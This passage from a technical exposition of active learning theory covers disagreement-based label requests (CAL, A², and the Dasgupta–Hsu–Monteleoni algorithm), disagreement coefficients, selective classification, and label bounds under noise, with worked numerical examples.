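| Separator, 100 dimensions | 100 | 25 | 10,000 | 17,000 | 1,000,000 | 33,000 |

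In two rows the bound at ε = 0.01 is higher than the passive figure. CAL never requests more labels than a passive learner, so the bound is uninformative there, and the theory guarantees no savings for a high-dimensional problem that needs only 99 per cent accuracy. At ε = 0.0001 the bound is informative in every row, and the gain for separators in 100 dimensions is about thirtyfold.

The figure of 2,700 for the short interval is also too high, because θ is the supremum of the ratio over all distances, and the bound applies it at every halving. The ratio is 100 only when r is about 0.01. If we count labels separately at each distance, the whole line is in dispute until r falls to 0.01, and CAL requests about d/w = 200 labels. After that the ratio is at most 4, so each halving takes about 8 labels, and the six or seven halvings from 0.01 to 0.0001 take about 53. The total is near 250, and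 most of those labels are used to find the first positive example.

### When a large coefficient is unavoidable

CAL itself cannot escape θ. After m examples, a hypothesis whose distance from h* is at most 1/m has survived with probability at least (1 − 1/m)^m, which is about 37 per cent unless m is very small. Take any input in DIS(B(h*, 1/m)). At least one hypothesis in that ball labels it differently from h*, and with probability of about 37 per cent or more that hypothesis is still there. So the chance that CAL requests the next label is at least about

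0.37 × P(DIS(B(h*, 1/m))).

If the ratio in the definition of θ is large at distance 1/m, CAL is more likely to request the label of the m-th example. Hanneke therefore describes the bounds for disagreement-based methods as often fairly tight, meaning that the methods do request nearly as many labels as the bounds allow.

Wiener and colleagues turned this into an exact criterion. For a class of finite VC dimension, on problems where passive learning needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, CAL achieves an exponential improvement if and only if θ(ε) grows no faster than some power of log(1/ε). An interval of fixed width w meets this criterion because its coefficient stops growing once ε is below w, but a single-point interval does not. Hanneke's *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) adds that a related quantity, the version space compression set size, sometimes gives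 a smaller bound for CAL than θ does.

A cleverer learner could avoid the dependence on θ in some problems, but not in the following one. Each of 200 inputs, divided into 10 groups of 20, has probability 0.001, and one other input has the remaining 0.8. Every rule in the class gives + to exactly one input in each group and − to everything else. The VC dimension is 10, because a rule can choose freely in each group but cannot give + to two inputs from the same group.

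A rule that picks the wrong input in a group makes two mistakes there, which adds 0.002 to its error. To reach error 0.004, a learner that returns a rule from the class can be wrong about at most two groups, so it has to find the positive input in eight groups. Finding one input among 20 takes about ten requests on average, whatever order the learner uses. The learner therefore needs roughly 80 labels.

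A ball of radius just over 0.004 contains rules that move the + in any one group to any other place in that group, so all 200 inputs are in the region of disagreement and θ(0.004) = 0.2/0.004 = 50. Doubling the size of every group doubles both θ and the number of labels needed. Doubling both the number of groups and ε leaves θ at 50 but doubles d and the number of labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to dθ for any strategy, with a constant of about one sixth.

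According to Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Hanneke's survey also gives a lower bound of order dθ for some problems. The bound does not hold for separators on the uniform sphere, where dθ is of order d√d and an aggressive learner needs about √d times fewer labels than that. Hanneke acknowledges that disagreement-based learning is "sometimes not optimal".

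### One classifier for several populations

Zhang and Zhou study a learner that must find a single hypothesis that does well on all of k distributions. For example, a hospital group might want one diagnostic rule that is accurate at each of its k sites, so the relevant error is the one at the worst site. The largest disagreement coefficient among the k distributions is denoted θ_max.

The best earlier bound, from Rittler and Chaudhuri in 2023, was of order kdθ_max ln(1/ε). It counts the labels for a full d-dimensional learning problem at every site. Blum and colleagues had shown in 2017 that passive learners can avoid this, because what a learner finds out about the rule at one site also helps at the others. Their method fits a hypothesis to a mixture of the sites. The hypothesis must do well on a fair fraction of them, and the method then sets those sites aside and repeats on the rest. It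 uses about (d + k)/ε labels instead of dk/ε. So when θ_max was near its maximum of 1/ε, the active bound was worse than the passive one.

Zhang and Zhou put the passive method inside a CAL-style loop. In round n the target error is 2⁻ⁿ. The learner draws about (d + k)·2ⁿ examples, requests labels for those in the current region of disagreement, infers the other labels, and passes the lot to the passive method. It then keeps only the hypotheses whose distance from the result is at most 2·2⁻ⁿ at every site. That leaves all survivors within 4·2⁻ⁿ of h*, so at each site the region has probability of order θ_max·2⁻ⁿ. The product of examples and share is again free of n, and the total comes to the order of

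(d + k) · θ_max · ln(1/ε) labels,

with further logarithms left out. For d = 10, k = 20, θ_max = 7.3 and ε = 0.01, the older expression gives about 6,700 and the new one about 1,000. The result allows a little noise, as long as the best error rate is at most a hundredth of ε.

Zhang and Zhou show that pooling the sites into one average distribution and running ordinary active learning on it, with target error ε/k, can reintroduce the factor of k through θ. In their example, site i puts probability 1 − ε on a common input and ε on its own input xᵢ. The class contains the all-negative rule, which is h*, and, for each i, a rule that labels only xᵢ positive. At any single site, the disputed inputs have probability ε and every rule is within ε of h*, so the coefficient is 1. In the average distribution, each xᵢ has probability only ε/k, so each of the other rules is ε/k from h*. Together they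 still dispute inputs with total probability ε, so the coefficient is k.

Zhang and Zhou also prove a lower bound of order kθ_max for learners that must return a hypothesis from the class. For any such learner, there is a noise-free problem, made of k sites with disjoint sets of about θ_max inputs each, on which it fails with probability at least 0.3 unless it requests that many labels. The class must be rich enough to contain such problems, which they state as a condition on its star number. Since Hanneke's lower bound is of order dθ, and the larger of d and k is at least half of d + k, no general bound can improve on (d + k)θ_max by more than the factor ln(1/ε).

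With more noise, requesting labels only where hypotheses disagree is no longer enough when there are several distributions. Suppose that two hypotheses remain. At site 1, the first makes no errors and the second errs on 10 per cent of inputs. At site 2, they disagree on 5 per cent of inputs, where the first is always wrong, and they make the same errors on a further fraction c of inputs. If c is 2 per cent, the first hypothesis is better, with a worst-site error of 7 per cent against 10 per cent for the second. If c is 8 per cent, the second is better, with 10 per cent against 13. The better choice therefore depends on c, which the learner can measure only by requesting labels for inputs on which the hypotheses agree. Zhang and Zhou show that, for this reason, learners restricted to the class need on the order of kν/ε² labels, a requirement that does not arise with a single distribution.

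### Setting a labelling budget in advance

CAL never uses θ to choose which labels to request or to decide when to stop. But the batch version by Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz needs θ, or an upper bound on it, to set the size of its batches.

Nobody can predict beforehand how many labels a run will need, because θ is defined around h*, the hypothesis the learner is trying to find. An interval that covers half of the inputs has θ = 4, and one that covers a thousandth has θ = 1,000. The unlabelled examples look the same in both cases, so the learner can't distinguish them before the first label arrives. Someone planning the annotation can therefore say only that the run will need few labels if the interval turns out to be wide.

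A small label budget can be guaranteed when the coefficient is small for every target. This holds for thresholds, where θ is at most 2 under any distribution, and for separators under the uniform distribution on the sphere, where all targets have the same coefficient by symmetry. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) defines θ as the largest value over all hypotheses in the class, measuring distances on a fixed set of data points, and derives an upper bound on it for decision trees. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* uses the term "logarithmic disagreement" only if θ(ε) is of order log(1/ε) uniformly over the distributions and targets it studies. For intervals with uniformly distributed inputs, the largest θ(ε) over the class is 1/ε, so a budget sufficient for every target is no smaller than the passive learner's.

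## Abstaining and asking as two uses of one region

CAL requests labels in the region of disagreement. A classifier already in service can instead decline to answer there and leave the case to a person or a slower method. Research on classifiers that abstain predates CAL and goes back to papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970. In the realizable case, the number of labels CAL requests and the number of cases such a classifier declines both depend on the probability that a new example falls in the region.

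### Answering only where all survivors agree

A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier f and a function g that determines, for each input, whether to output f's answer or abstain. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those inputs. A classifier that answers 900 of 1,000 inputs and gets 9 of them wrong has a coverage of 90 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent.

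*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies how much a classifier can cover if it must never make a mistake. Given a random labelled sample, its consistent selective strategy picks any hypothesis f from the version space. It uses f to answer where all hypotheses in the version space agree and abstains in the region of disagreement, whereas most methods abstain where some confidence score is low. In the realizable case, its answers are correct for the same reason as CAL's inferred labels, so the risk is zero for every sample. In the earlier rectangle example, this classifier answers + between (2, 2) and (4, 3), answers − at (7, 3), and abstains at (5, 3).

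No strategy that is guaranteed to avoid mistakes can answer on more inputs than one that abstains only where the classifiers consistent with the labels disagree. Suppose a strategy answers + on an input where they disagree. At least one of these classifiers labels that input −, and it fits every label seen so far, so it could be the true rule and the answer could be wrong. The same argument applies if the strategy answers −.

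A learner that accepts some risk can increase its coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener extend the strategy by answering each disputed input with probability α. Suppose the region of disagreement has probability 10 per cent and f errs on 3 per cent of all inputs. With α = 0, coverage is 90 per cent and risk is zero. With α = 1/2, coverage is 95 per cent and risk is 1.5/95, or about 1.6 per cent. With α = 1, the classifier answers every input and errs 3 per cent of the time.

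The region is also useful to classifiers that abstain for other reasons, because abstaining outside it gains nothing. Linear classifiers that abstain usually do so near the boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved the trade-off between risk and coverage by having them abstain only on inputs that were also in the region of disagreement.

### How much such a classifier can cover

For a class of N hypotheses, the consistent selective strategy abstains, with probability at least 1 − δ, on at most a share

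(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

of the inputs after m examples. The proof resembles the passive one, but it counts sets of hypotheses. If the members of a set together dispute more than a share ε of the inputs, the whole set survives only if all m examples miss that region, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^N sets, so N ln 2 takes the place of ln N. With N = 100, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the abstention rate is at most 0.72 per cent, while the corresponding bound on the error of any surviving hypothesis is 0.076 per cent.

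El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the dependence on N is unavoidable in general. If each of N rules gives + to a different input, a − label eliminates only one rule. For thresholds, however, the bound is useless. With a million thresholds and 10,000 examples, it is about 69, although the true abstention rate is around 0.02 per cent.

Infinite classes can be worse still, even if they are easy to learn passively. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, like the brackets ) (, and let the true rule be a straight line through the gap. Because the arcs are curved, a line can cut off a tiny piece of one arc and leave the rest of it on the correct side. The arcs are placed so that such a line never crosses the other arc. So for any input outside the sample, one line that fits the sample gives + and another gives −.

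The classifier therefore abstains on every new input, however many labels it has, and CAL requests every label. Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of only 3, so after 10,000 labels every line consistent with them probably misclassifies less than 1 per cent of inputs. The disagreement coefficient θ(ε) still takes its largest possible value, 1/ε.

### Every request is an abstention

After t − 1 examples, CAL has the same version space as a passive learner that saw all t − 1 labels. It therefore requests the label of example t exactly when the consistent selective strategy, trained on the first t − 1 examples, would abstain on it. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener decide whether to abstain with the same two fits that CAL uses, and they point out the similarity to the method of Cohn and colleagues.

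Let Δₜ be the probability of the region of disagreement after t examples, which is also the classifier's abstention rate. The next example is independent of the earlier ones, so it falls in the region with probability Δₜ. Adding up over m examples gives

E[number of requests] = E[Δ₀] + E[Δ₁] + ... + E[Δₘ₋₁].

For a threshold in the middle of the range, the abstention rate after n examples is close to 2/(n + 1), and summing this rate over 1,000 examples gives the 13.6 labels found earlier.

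This identity lets us convert results about abstaining into results about asking, and vice versa. If the abstention rate falls like c/t, the number of requests grows like c ln m. Because the region never grows, each of the m terms is at least E[Δₘ], so the expected abstention rate after m examples is at most the expected number of requests divided by m. If CAL requests 200 of 10,000 labels on average, a selective classifier trained on all 10,000 examples abstains on at most 2 per cent of inputs on average.

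*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) used this connection to reduce active learning on a stream to selective classification in the realizable case. The reduction preserves fast rates, so an abstention rate that falls quickly enough gives CAL an exponential saving in labels. Wiener and colleagues later proved, under the same two conditions as their criterion for θ, that the abstention rate after m examples is at most polylog(m)/m if and only if CAL reaches error ε with at most polylog(1/ε) labels.

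The condition that passive learning needs at least about 1/ε labels is required only for inferring from a small label count that the abstention rate falls quickly. CAL never requests more labels than a passive learner, so if passive learning solves a problem with very few labels, CAL also needs few, even if the region of disagreement stays large.

### The labels that determine the version space

The region shrinks quickly for thresholds and not at all for the two arcs, partly because the two classes differ in how many labels are needed to determine the version space. The version space compression set, which El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced in 2010, is the smallest subset of a labelled sample that leaves the same version space as the whole sample. Its size is written n̂.

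For thresholds, n̂ is at most 2, because the largest example labeled − and the smallest labeled + determine which thresholds are consistent with the labels. In the earlier run with six examples, these were 0.44 and 0.55, although CAL requested four labels. When a learner of rectangles has seen only − labels, n̂ equals the sample size, because leaving out any example would allow a tiny rectangle around it.

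Hanneke arrived at the same number in 2007 from the theory of teaching. A teacher who knows h* could show a student just n̂ labelled examples, and the student could work out the labels of the rest of the sample. CAL has no teacher to choose its examples, but the labels it requests still determine the version space, so it always requests at least n̂ of them.

An upper bound on the chance of a request comes from leaving out one example at a time, a step that Wiener and colleagues use in a proof about θ:

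1. Draw m + 1 labelled examples, and call an example indispensable if it lies in the region of disagreement left by the other m.
2. Every compression set contains all the indispensable examples. If one is missing, some hypothesis that fits the other m labels gets the missing example wrong, so the version space is larger than it should be. There are therefore at most n̂ indispensable examples.
3. The examples come independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be indispensable. The last one is therefore indispensable with probability at most E[n̂]/(m + 1).
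4. CAL requests the label of the last example exactly when that example is indispensable.

This gives

P(request after m examples) ≤ E[n̂ₘ₊₁]/(m + 1),

where n̂ₘ₊₁ is the size of the compression set for m + 1 examples. For a threshold in the middle of the range, n̂ is 2 unless all the examples fall on one side, when it is 1. Its expected value is 2 − 1/2ᵐ, so the bound equals the exact probability derived earlier. For other classes the bound can be loose, for example when two examples rule out the same hypotheses. A compression set needs one of them, but neither is indispensable while the other is present.

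If n̂ never exceeds 20, the expected number of requests over a million examples is at most 20 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1,000,000), or about 288.

Step 3 fails if the examples do not arrive in random order. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.5 and the inputs arrive as 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and so on. Each is below the smallest input known to be +, so CAL requests every label, although n̂ stays at 1. The zero-error guarantee still holds, since it depends only on h* remaining in the version space. "Knows what it knows" learning, which does not assume random examples, has to bound the number of abstentions another way.

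Wiener and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with high probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate after m examples is at most

(10n̂ ln(em/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ))/m,

where e is the base of natural logarithms. Unlike θ, n̂ depends only on the labelled sample, so a learner can evaluate this bound without knowing h*. For a threshold with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 it gives about 2 per cent, a hundred times the true rate. A learner with spare unlabelled examples would do better to count how often the classifier abstains on them.

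### Gaussian mixtures and rectangles

A bound on n̂ for a given class and input distribution also bounds the number of labels that CAL will request. El-Yaniv and Wiener found such a bound for flat separators in k dimensions, with inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians (several bell-shaped clouds of points). A point's label can matter only if the point is a corner of the convex hull of the + points or of the − points (the smallest convex shape that contains them), because the corners' labels determine the labels of all other points in the hull. The number of corners grows slowly with the sample size m, and with 95 per cent probability n̂ is at most a constant times (log m)^(k−1).

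From this, Wiener and colleagues derive a label complexity for CAL of order (log(1/ε))^k, ignoring the dependence on δ. The best earlier bound had an exponent of order k². The new bound holds whichever separator is the true one, so someone planning annotation could rely on it in advance, up to a constant the theorem does not specify.

This is an exponential saving, but in many dimensions it appears only at tiny error rates. In ten dimensions the VC dimension is 11. If we ignore all constants, (ln(1/ε))^10 exceeds the passive figure of 11/ε for every ε from 20 per cent down to about 10⁻¹⁴. Some of the growth with dimension is real, since on some Gaussian mixtures CAL must request on the order of (log m)^((k−1)/2) labels from m examples.

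For rectangles in k dimensions, Wiener and colleagues assume that the coordinates of an input are independent and continuous, and that every rectangle in the class has probability at least λ. The lower limit λ excludes the tiny rectangles that forced CAL to request every label. With probability at least 1 − δ,

n̂ ≤ (8k/λ) ln(8k/δ),

whatever the size of the sample. For k = 2, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 this is about 460, for ten thousand examples or ten million.

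The proof builds a set of examples that determines the version space. It takes the 2k outermost positive examples, one in each direction, which fix the smallest box around all the positive examples. Then, for each of the box's 2k faces, it adds the negative examples beyond the face, nearest first, stopping at the first one directly opposite the face. Each of these negative examples has a chance of at least about λ/2 of lying directly opposite, so the number added for each face is of order 1/λ.

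The resulting label bound for CAL grows like k/λ, up to logarithmic factors, while the previous bound grew like k³. Wiener and colleagues also show that, for uniformly distributed inputs, every active learner needs at least about k log₂(1/(4kε)) labels on some rectangle in the class, and at least about 1/λ labels on some rectangle. For a fixed λ, the number of labels CAL needs is therefore within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

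### Compression and the disagreement coefficient

The compression set size n̂ and θ agree to within a factor of about d. Wiener and colleagues show that θ(ε) is at most the larger of 512 and 16 times the largest typical n̂ for samples of up to about 1/ε examples, where the typical n̂ is the size it stays within 95 per cent of the time. Conversely, n̂ is at most of order dθ, up to logarithmic factors.

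That factor can make a large difference to a label bound. In the earlier example, h* labels 100 equally likely inputs −. If the class now contains every rule that labels at most ten of them +, the VC dimension is 10 and θ is still 100, so dθ is 1,000. But CAL can never request more than 100 labels, because each input needs only one, and n̂ is also at most 100. The bound based on θ is therefore too high by a factor of d, which is 10.

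CAL always requests at least n̂ labels and, with high probability, no more than n̂ times some logarithmic factors, so n̂ describes its behaviour more accurately than θ does. But n̂ is harder to calculate, and the upper bound has large constants. For a threshold, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 9,700 requests, nearly ten times the number of examples. The bound is useful for showing how the label count grows.

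With imperfect labels, a classifier can't be guaranteed to make no mistakes. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener aim instead to match the best hypothesis in the class, and show that the abstention region shrinks at a rate that depends on θ under a condition on the noise. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019) also study abstention and active learning together in the agnostic case.

### When no answer comes back

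A learner that requests labels in the region of disagreement can shrink the region, whereas a classifier that abstains there and never learns the correct labels leaves it unchanged. For a threshold in the middle of the range, a selective classifier trained on nine labelled examples abstains on about 20 per cent of inputs on average. Without further training, it will abstain about 200 times in the next 1,000 inputs and about 2,000 times in the next 10,000. CAL, starting from the same nine examples and so the same region, requests about 9 labels in the next 1,000 inputs and about 14 in the next 10,000, because the labels it receives shrink the region.

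An unanswered request leaves the version space unchanged, with h* still in it, so the learner's later answers remain correct and it only loses time. Suppose a labeller answers each request with probability one half, whatever the input. Then the region after n examples is the one CAL would have after seeing a random half of them. Over 1,000 examples, the learner makes about 24 requests and receives about 12 answers, compared with 13.6 requests when all are answered.

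A labeller's failure to answer does much more harm if it depends on the input. If the labeller never answers for inputs between 0.48 and 0.52, perhaps because those cases are the hardest, the learner can never rule out any threshold in that range. The region of disagreement then always has a probability of at least 4 per cent, and the learner keeps requesting at least 40 labels in every 1,000 examples. On those inputs, it is no better off than the classifier that only abstains.

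Noisy labels add another kind of uncertainty. If an input's label is close to a coin flip, the learner may be justified in abstaining on it even after requesting many labels.

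## Noisy labels and imperfect hypotheses

CAL's guarantees hold only as long as h* agrees with every label. When labels can be wrong, or no hypothesis in the class is perfect, h* is the best hypothesis in the class. It still sometimes contradicts a label, and CAL then discards it permanently.

### How one wrong label breaks CAL

Suppose numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct threshold is 0.5, and the labeller is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The first number is 0.8, and the labeller mistakenly labels it −. Every threshold at or below 0.8 would label it +, so CAL discards them all, including 0.5. The remaining thresholds, between 0.8 and 1, all label everything below 0.8 as −. CAL therefore infers − for every later number between 0.5 and 0.8 and never requests a label there, although a few such labels would expose the mistake. After 1,000 examples, about 300 of its inferred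 labels are wrong, and none of them conflicts with any other label it has.

This happens often. CAL requests about 13.6 labels over 1,000 examples when no label is wrong, and at a 5 per cent error rate the chance that all of them are correct is only about a half. The effect of a mistake depends on when it occurs. If the surviving thresholds run from 0.44 to 0.55 at that point, the final threshold cannot be more than 0.06 off. A mistake among the first ten examples can lead to a much larger error, and it happens in about one run in five. A passive learner with 1,000 labels has about 50 wrong ones, but they hardly affect the result because it picks the threshold that contradicts the fewest labels. CAL lacks this protection because it eliminates thresholds on the basis of a single label.

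Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, point out that learners of this type may never converge to the best predictor, even with unlimited labels. Their remedy is to request each label with a chosen probability and weight it accordingly. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, note that most active learning strategies select noisy examples disproportionately, because examples near the border between two categories are often both the most informative and the most likely to be mislabeled.

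To tolerate noise, a learner must keep a hypothesis until the evidence against it is statistically convincing. The remaining hypotheses form the candidate set, which replaces the version space.

### A²: eliminating with confidence bounds

Balcan and colleagues built A² (short for "agnostic active"), the first such learner that works whatever the source of the noise, even an adversary. It assumes only that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution.

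A² works in rounds. In each one it does the following.

1. It draws random examples from the region of disagreement of the current candidate set and requests their labels.
2. From these labels it computes, for every candidate, a lower and an upper confidence bound on the candidate's error rate inside the region.
3. It drops a candidate only if its lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound of any candidate.
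4. If the remaining candidates dispute less than half as much probability as at the start of the round, a new round begins on the smaller region. Otherwise A² requests more labels from the same region.

Suppose that the thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 err on 20, 6 and 33 per cent of the sample, and that each estimate is accurate to within 8 points. The smallest upper bound is 14 per cent, for the threshold 0.5. A² drops 0.8 because its lower bound, 25 per cent, is higher than that. It keeps 0.3, whose lower bound is 12 per cent, at least until more labels arrive.

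As long as the bounds hold, A² cannot drop h*. The lower bound on h*'s error is at most its true error, which is at most the true error of any other candidate, which is at most that candidate's upper bound. To make all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ, A² sets the failure probability of the k-th computation to δ/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to δ.

This argument needs h* to be the best candidate inside the region, where A² takes its labels, and not just on all inputs. It is, because the candidates give the same answers everywhere else. If the region has probability Δ, the error of a candidate h splits into

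err(h) = Δ · (error of h inside the region) + (1 − Δ) · (error of h outside it),

and the last term is the same for every candidate, however large it is. The whole difference between two candidates therefore lies inside.

Sampling inside the region of disagreement also magnifies the differences between candidates. Suppose the region contains a fraction Δ = 0.2 of the inputs, and two candidates err on 10 and 30 per cent of the inputs inside it. Their error rates differ by 20 points inside the region but only 4 points overall. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) explains that this magnification, by a factor of 1/Δ, makes it much easier to determine which candidate is worse. To compare candidates to within 0.01 overall, a learner needs a precision of only 0.05 inside the region. That takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 labels, compared with 1/0.01² = 10,000 for the crudest passive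 comparison.

A² stops when Δ times the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound is at most ε. It then returns the candidate with the smallest upper bound, whose error is within ε of the best.

### Where the noise stops the region from shrinking

For thresholds, Balcan and colleagues proved that A² keeps the exponential saving if ν is below ε/16. If ν is larger than ε, A² needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors.

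In the worst case, all the mistakes of h* fall inside the region, so its error rate there is ν/Δ. While Δ is many times larger than ν, that rate is low, and a fixed number of labels is enough to halve the region. When Δ has shrunk to the order of ν, the labels inside may be little better than coin flips, and A² may be unable to halve the region again. It then has to compare the remaining candidates directly. An overall precision of ε requires a precision of about ε/ν inside the region, which takes about (ν/ε)² labels. With ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that means a precision of 0.2 and about 25 labels.

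For separators through the centre of a sphere, the theorem holds only at lower noise, with ν below ε/(16√d). Balcan and colleagues prove that, with slightly stricter confidence bounds, A² never needs more than about twice as many labels as a passive learner that relies on the same kind of bounds. They regarded the work as a proof of possibility. A² must keep bounds for every hypothesis in the class and check whether the remaining ones disagree, which takes a great deal of computation for all but simple classes.

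### The 2007 algorithm: two fits and a margin

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, extended CAL's two-fit test to noisy labels. Their learner keeps a set S of examples whose labels it inferred and a set T of examples whose labels it requested. When a new example x arrives, the learner does the following.

1. Among the hypotheses that agree with every label in S and give x a +, it finds the one with the fewest mistakes on T. It does the same for hypotheses that give x a −. These two fits are h₊ and h₋.
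2. If one of the fits is impossible, or makes many more mistakes than the other on S and T together, the learner infers the label that the better fit gives and adds x to S.
3. If the two error rates are close, it requests the label and adds x to T.

The learner thus treats the labels it inferred as correct but allows for mistakes in the labels it requested. This makes sense because the inferred labels in S only have to match the predictions of h*, and the labeller may well contradict h*.

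"Close" has an exact meaning. With n examples stored, the gap between the error rates must exceed

β² + β(√err(h₊) + √err(h₋)), where β is about √(d ln n / n).

Suppose the learner has seen 10,000 examples of a threshold problem, δ is 0.05, and the better fit contradicts 2 per cent of the stored labels. With the constants of the proof, β is about 0.13, and the learner infers a label only if the other fit contradicts at least nearly 10 per cent. If the labeller is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the learner still requests labels for numbers within about 0.085 of the correct cut-off, or one new number in six. This is very cautious, because 10,000 labels locate a threshold far more precisely. Beygelzimer and colleagues complained that algorithms of this kind rely on bounds that are often loose in practice, so they may request far more labels than they need.

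### Why the stored data count as a random sample

Dasgupta and colleagues show that the learner can compare error rates as though the data were random, even though it chose which examples went into T and assigned the labels in S itself. This sampling bias would normally rule out standard confidence bounds.

S and T together contain every example that has arrived, so with their true labels they would be a random sample. The learner doesn't know the true labels in S, but the two hypotheses it compares both agree with every inferred label there. They therefore make the same mistakes on S, whatever the true labels are, and those mistakes cancel when the learner subtracts one error rate from the other.

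For example, let S hold 900 examples and T hold 100. One fit makes 12 mistakes on T and the other makes 20. Neither makes a mistake on the inferred labels in S, so their error rates over all 1,000 examples are 1.2 and 2.0 per cent. If 40 of the inferred labels differ from what the labeller would have answered, both fits make 40 more mistakes, and the true rates are 5.2 and 6.0 per cent. The difference is still 0.8 points, and the learner uses only the difference.

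With probability at least 1 − δ, the inferred labels match h*. Suppose they have matched so far, that h* gives the next example a +, and that the learner is about to infer −. Then h₊ made many more mistakes than h₋. Since h* was eligible for the fit that produced h₊, it made at least as many mistakes as h₊, and so also many more than h₋. The margin is wide enough that a gap of this size on a random sample means h* has a larger true error than h₋, which is impossible because h* has the lowest true error in the class.

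### The label bound with noise

The learner requests a label when the fit that opposes h* is not clearly worse than the other. Up to constants and logarithms, this means that some hypothesis with an error of order ν + d/n labels x differently from h*. Two hypotheses that err on 5 per cent of inputs each can differ on at most 10 per cent, so this hypothesis also lies within a distance of order ν + d/n from h*. By the definition of the disagreement coefficient, such inputs have probability at most of order

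θ · (ν + d/n).

Over m examples, the requests add up to about θ(νm + d ln m). To reach an excess error of ε, the learner needs as many unlabelled examples as a passive learner needs labelled ones, which is about d(ν + ε)/ε². Putting this in for m gives a label complexity of order

θ · d · (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)),

leaving out further logarithms. Without noise, the first term vanishes and the familiar bound for CAL remains.

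The d/n part depends on the choice of margin. If Dasgupta and colleagues had used a simpler margin that shrinks like 1/√n, the number of label requests in the noise-free case would grow like √m instead of ln m. For 10,000 examples, the sum of 1/√n is about 200 and the sum of 1/n is about 10. Their margin also makes the bound proportional to θ, whereas Hanneke's 2007 analysis of A² had θ². Detecting a hypothesis that errs on a fraction 1/θ of the region takes about θ² labels with a confidence bound whose width doesn't depend on the error rate, and about θ labels with one that tightens when errors are rare.

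Noise also limits how large θ can be. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) quotes a later analysis by Hanneke in which the coefficient is θ(ν + ε), which depends only on distances above ν + ε. This coefficient is at most 1/(ν + ε), which is 16.7 for ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Hanneke and Yang described bounds of this form as the best general ones in the earlier literature.

The term θνm grows linearly with the number of examples. For thresholds without noise, the chance of requesting a label keeps falling, but with arbitrary noise, the bound on that chance levels off at the order of θν. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) obtains a similar linear term for a related algorithm and notes that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

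Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on streams of up to 10,000 examples. In one run, the true rule was the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and the labeller flipped 10 per cent of labels at random. The learner requested 2,141 of the 10,000 labels. Its early requests were spread over the whole line, and later ones gathered around the two ends of the interval. For a box in the plane with 1 per cent noise, it requested 509 of 1,000 labels. The algorithm saved labels in both cases, but the problems were artificial and had only one or two dimensions.

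### Why no learner can avoid ν²/ε²

Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that on some problems, every active learner must request on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this lower bound to dν²/ε². The factor of d arises because a learner may have to settle d separate questions on which the labels are nearly evenly split.

Suppose there are eleven inputs. One has probability 5/6 and is always labelled −. The other ten share the remaining 1/6 equally, and at each of them one label is right 70 per cent of the time, though the learner doesn't know which. The class contains a rule for every combination of labels on these ten inputs, so d = 10. The best rule picks the more common label at each input and errs on 30 per cent of one sixth of the data, so ν = 0.05. Each wrong pick adds 0.0067 to the error, so with ε = 0.01 the learner can make one wrong pick but not two.

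Labels at one of the ten inputs give no information about the other nine, so the learner needs labels at every input. With 15 labels at an input, the majority is right 95 per cent of the time, so the ten inputs take 150 labels. In general, finding the more common label when its probability exceeds 1/2 by γ takes on the order of 1/γ² labels. Here γ is 0.2, so 1/γ² is 25, the same as ν²/ε². A smaller ε allows problems in which the two labels are closer to equally likely, so halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed.

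A passive learner faces the same ten questions, but five sixths of its labels go to the input whose label was never in doubt, so it needs about 900 labels to get 150 useful ones. When the uncertain inputs have a total probability of order ν, the passive learner needs about 1/ν times as many labels as the active one, which accounts for the passive figure of dν/ε².

### Active and passive learning at 5 per cent noise

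With ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the passive factor (ν + ε)/ε² is 600. The active factor before multiplying by θ is ν²/ε² + log₂(100), or about 25 + 6.6 = 31.6. The table omits constants and further logarithms, and uses θ at distances above 0.06.

| Problem | d | θ | Passive | Active bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 600 | 63 |
| Separator on a sphere, 10 dimensions | 10 | 7 | 6,000 | 2,200 |
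| Separator on a sphere, 100 dimensions | 100 | 16 | 60,000 | 50,000 |

The active learner's advantage is about tenfold for thresholds and almost disappears in 100 dimensions. It also stops growing once ε is much smaller than ν, because the passive label bound is then about dν/ε² and the active one about θdν²/ε², a ratio of about 1/(θν). With ν = 0.05, this ratio is 10 for θ = 2, however small ε becomes, and 1 for θ = 20, which means no guaranteed saving.

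The exponential saving in labels holds only down to an excess error of about the noise level. For a threshold with ν = 0.05, the bound gives about 11 labels for an excess error of 0.05, about 63 for 0.01 and about 5,000 for 0.001. With a small label budget, it makes sense to stop near 0.05. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes θ from the leading term of the bound with a different algorithm.

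### Massart and Tsybakov noise

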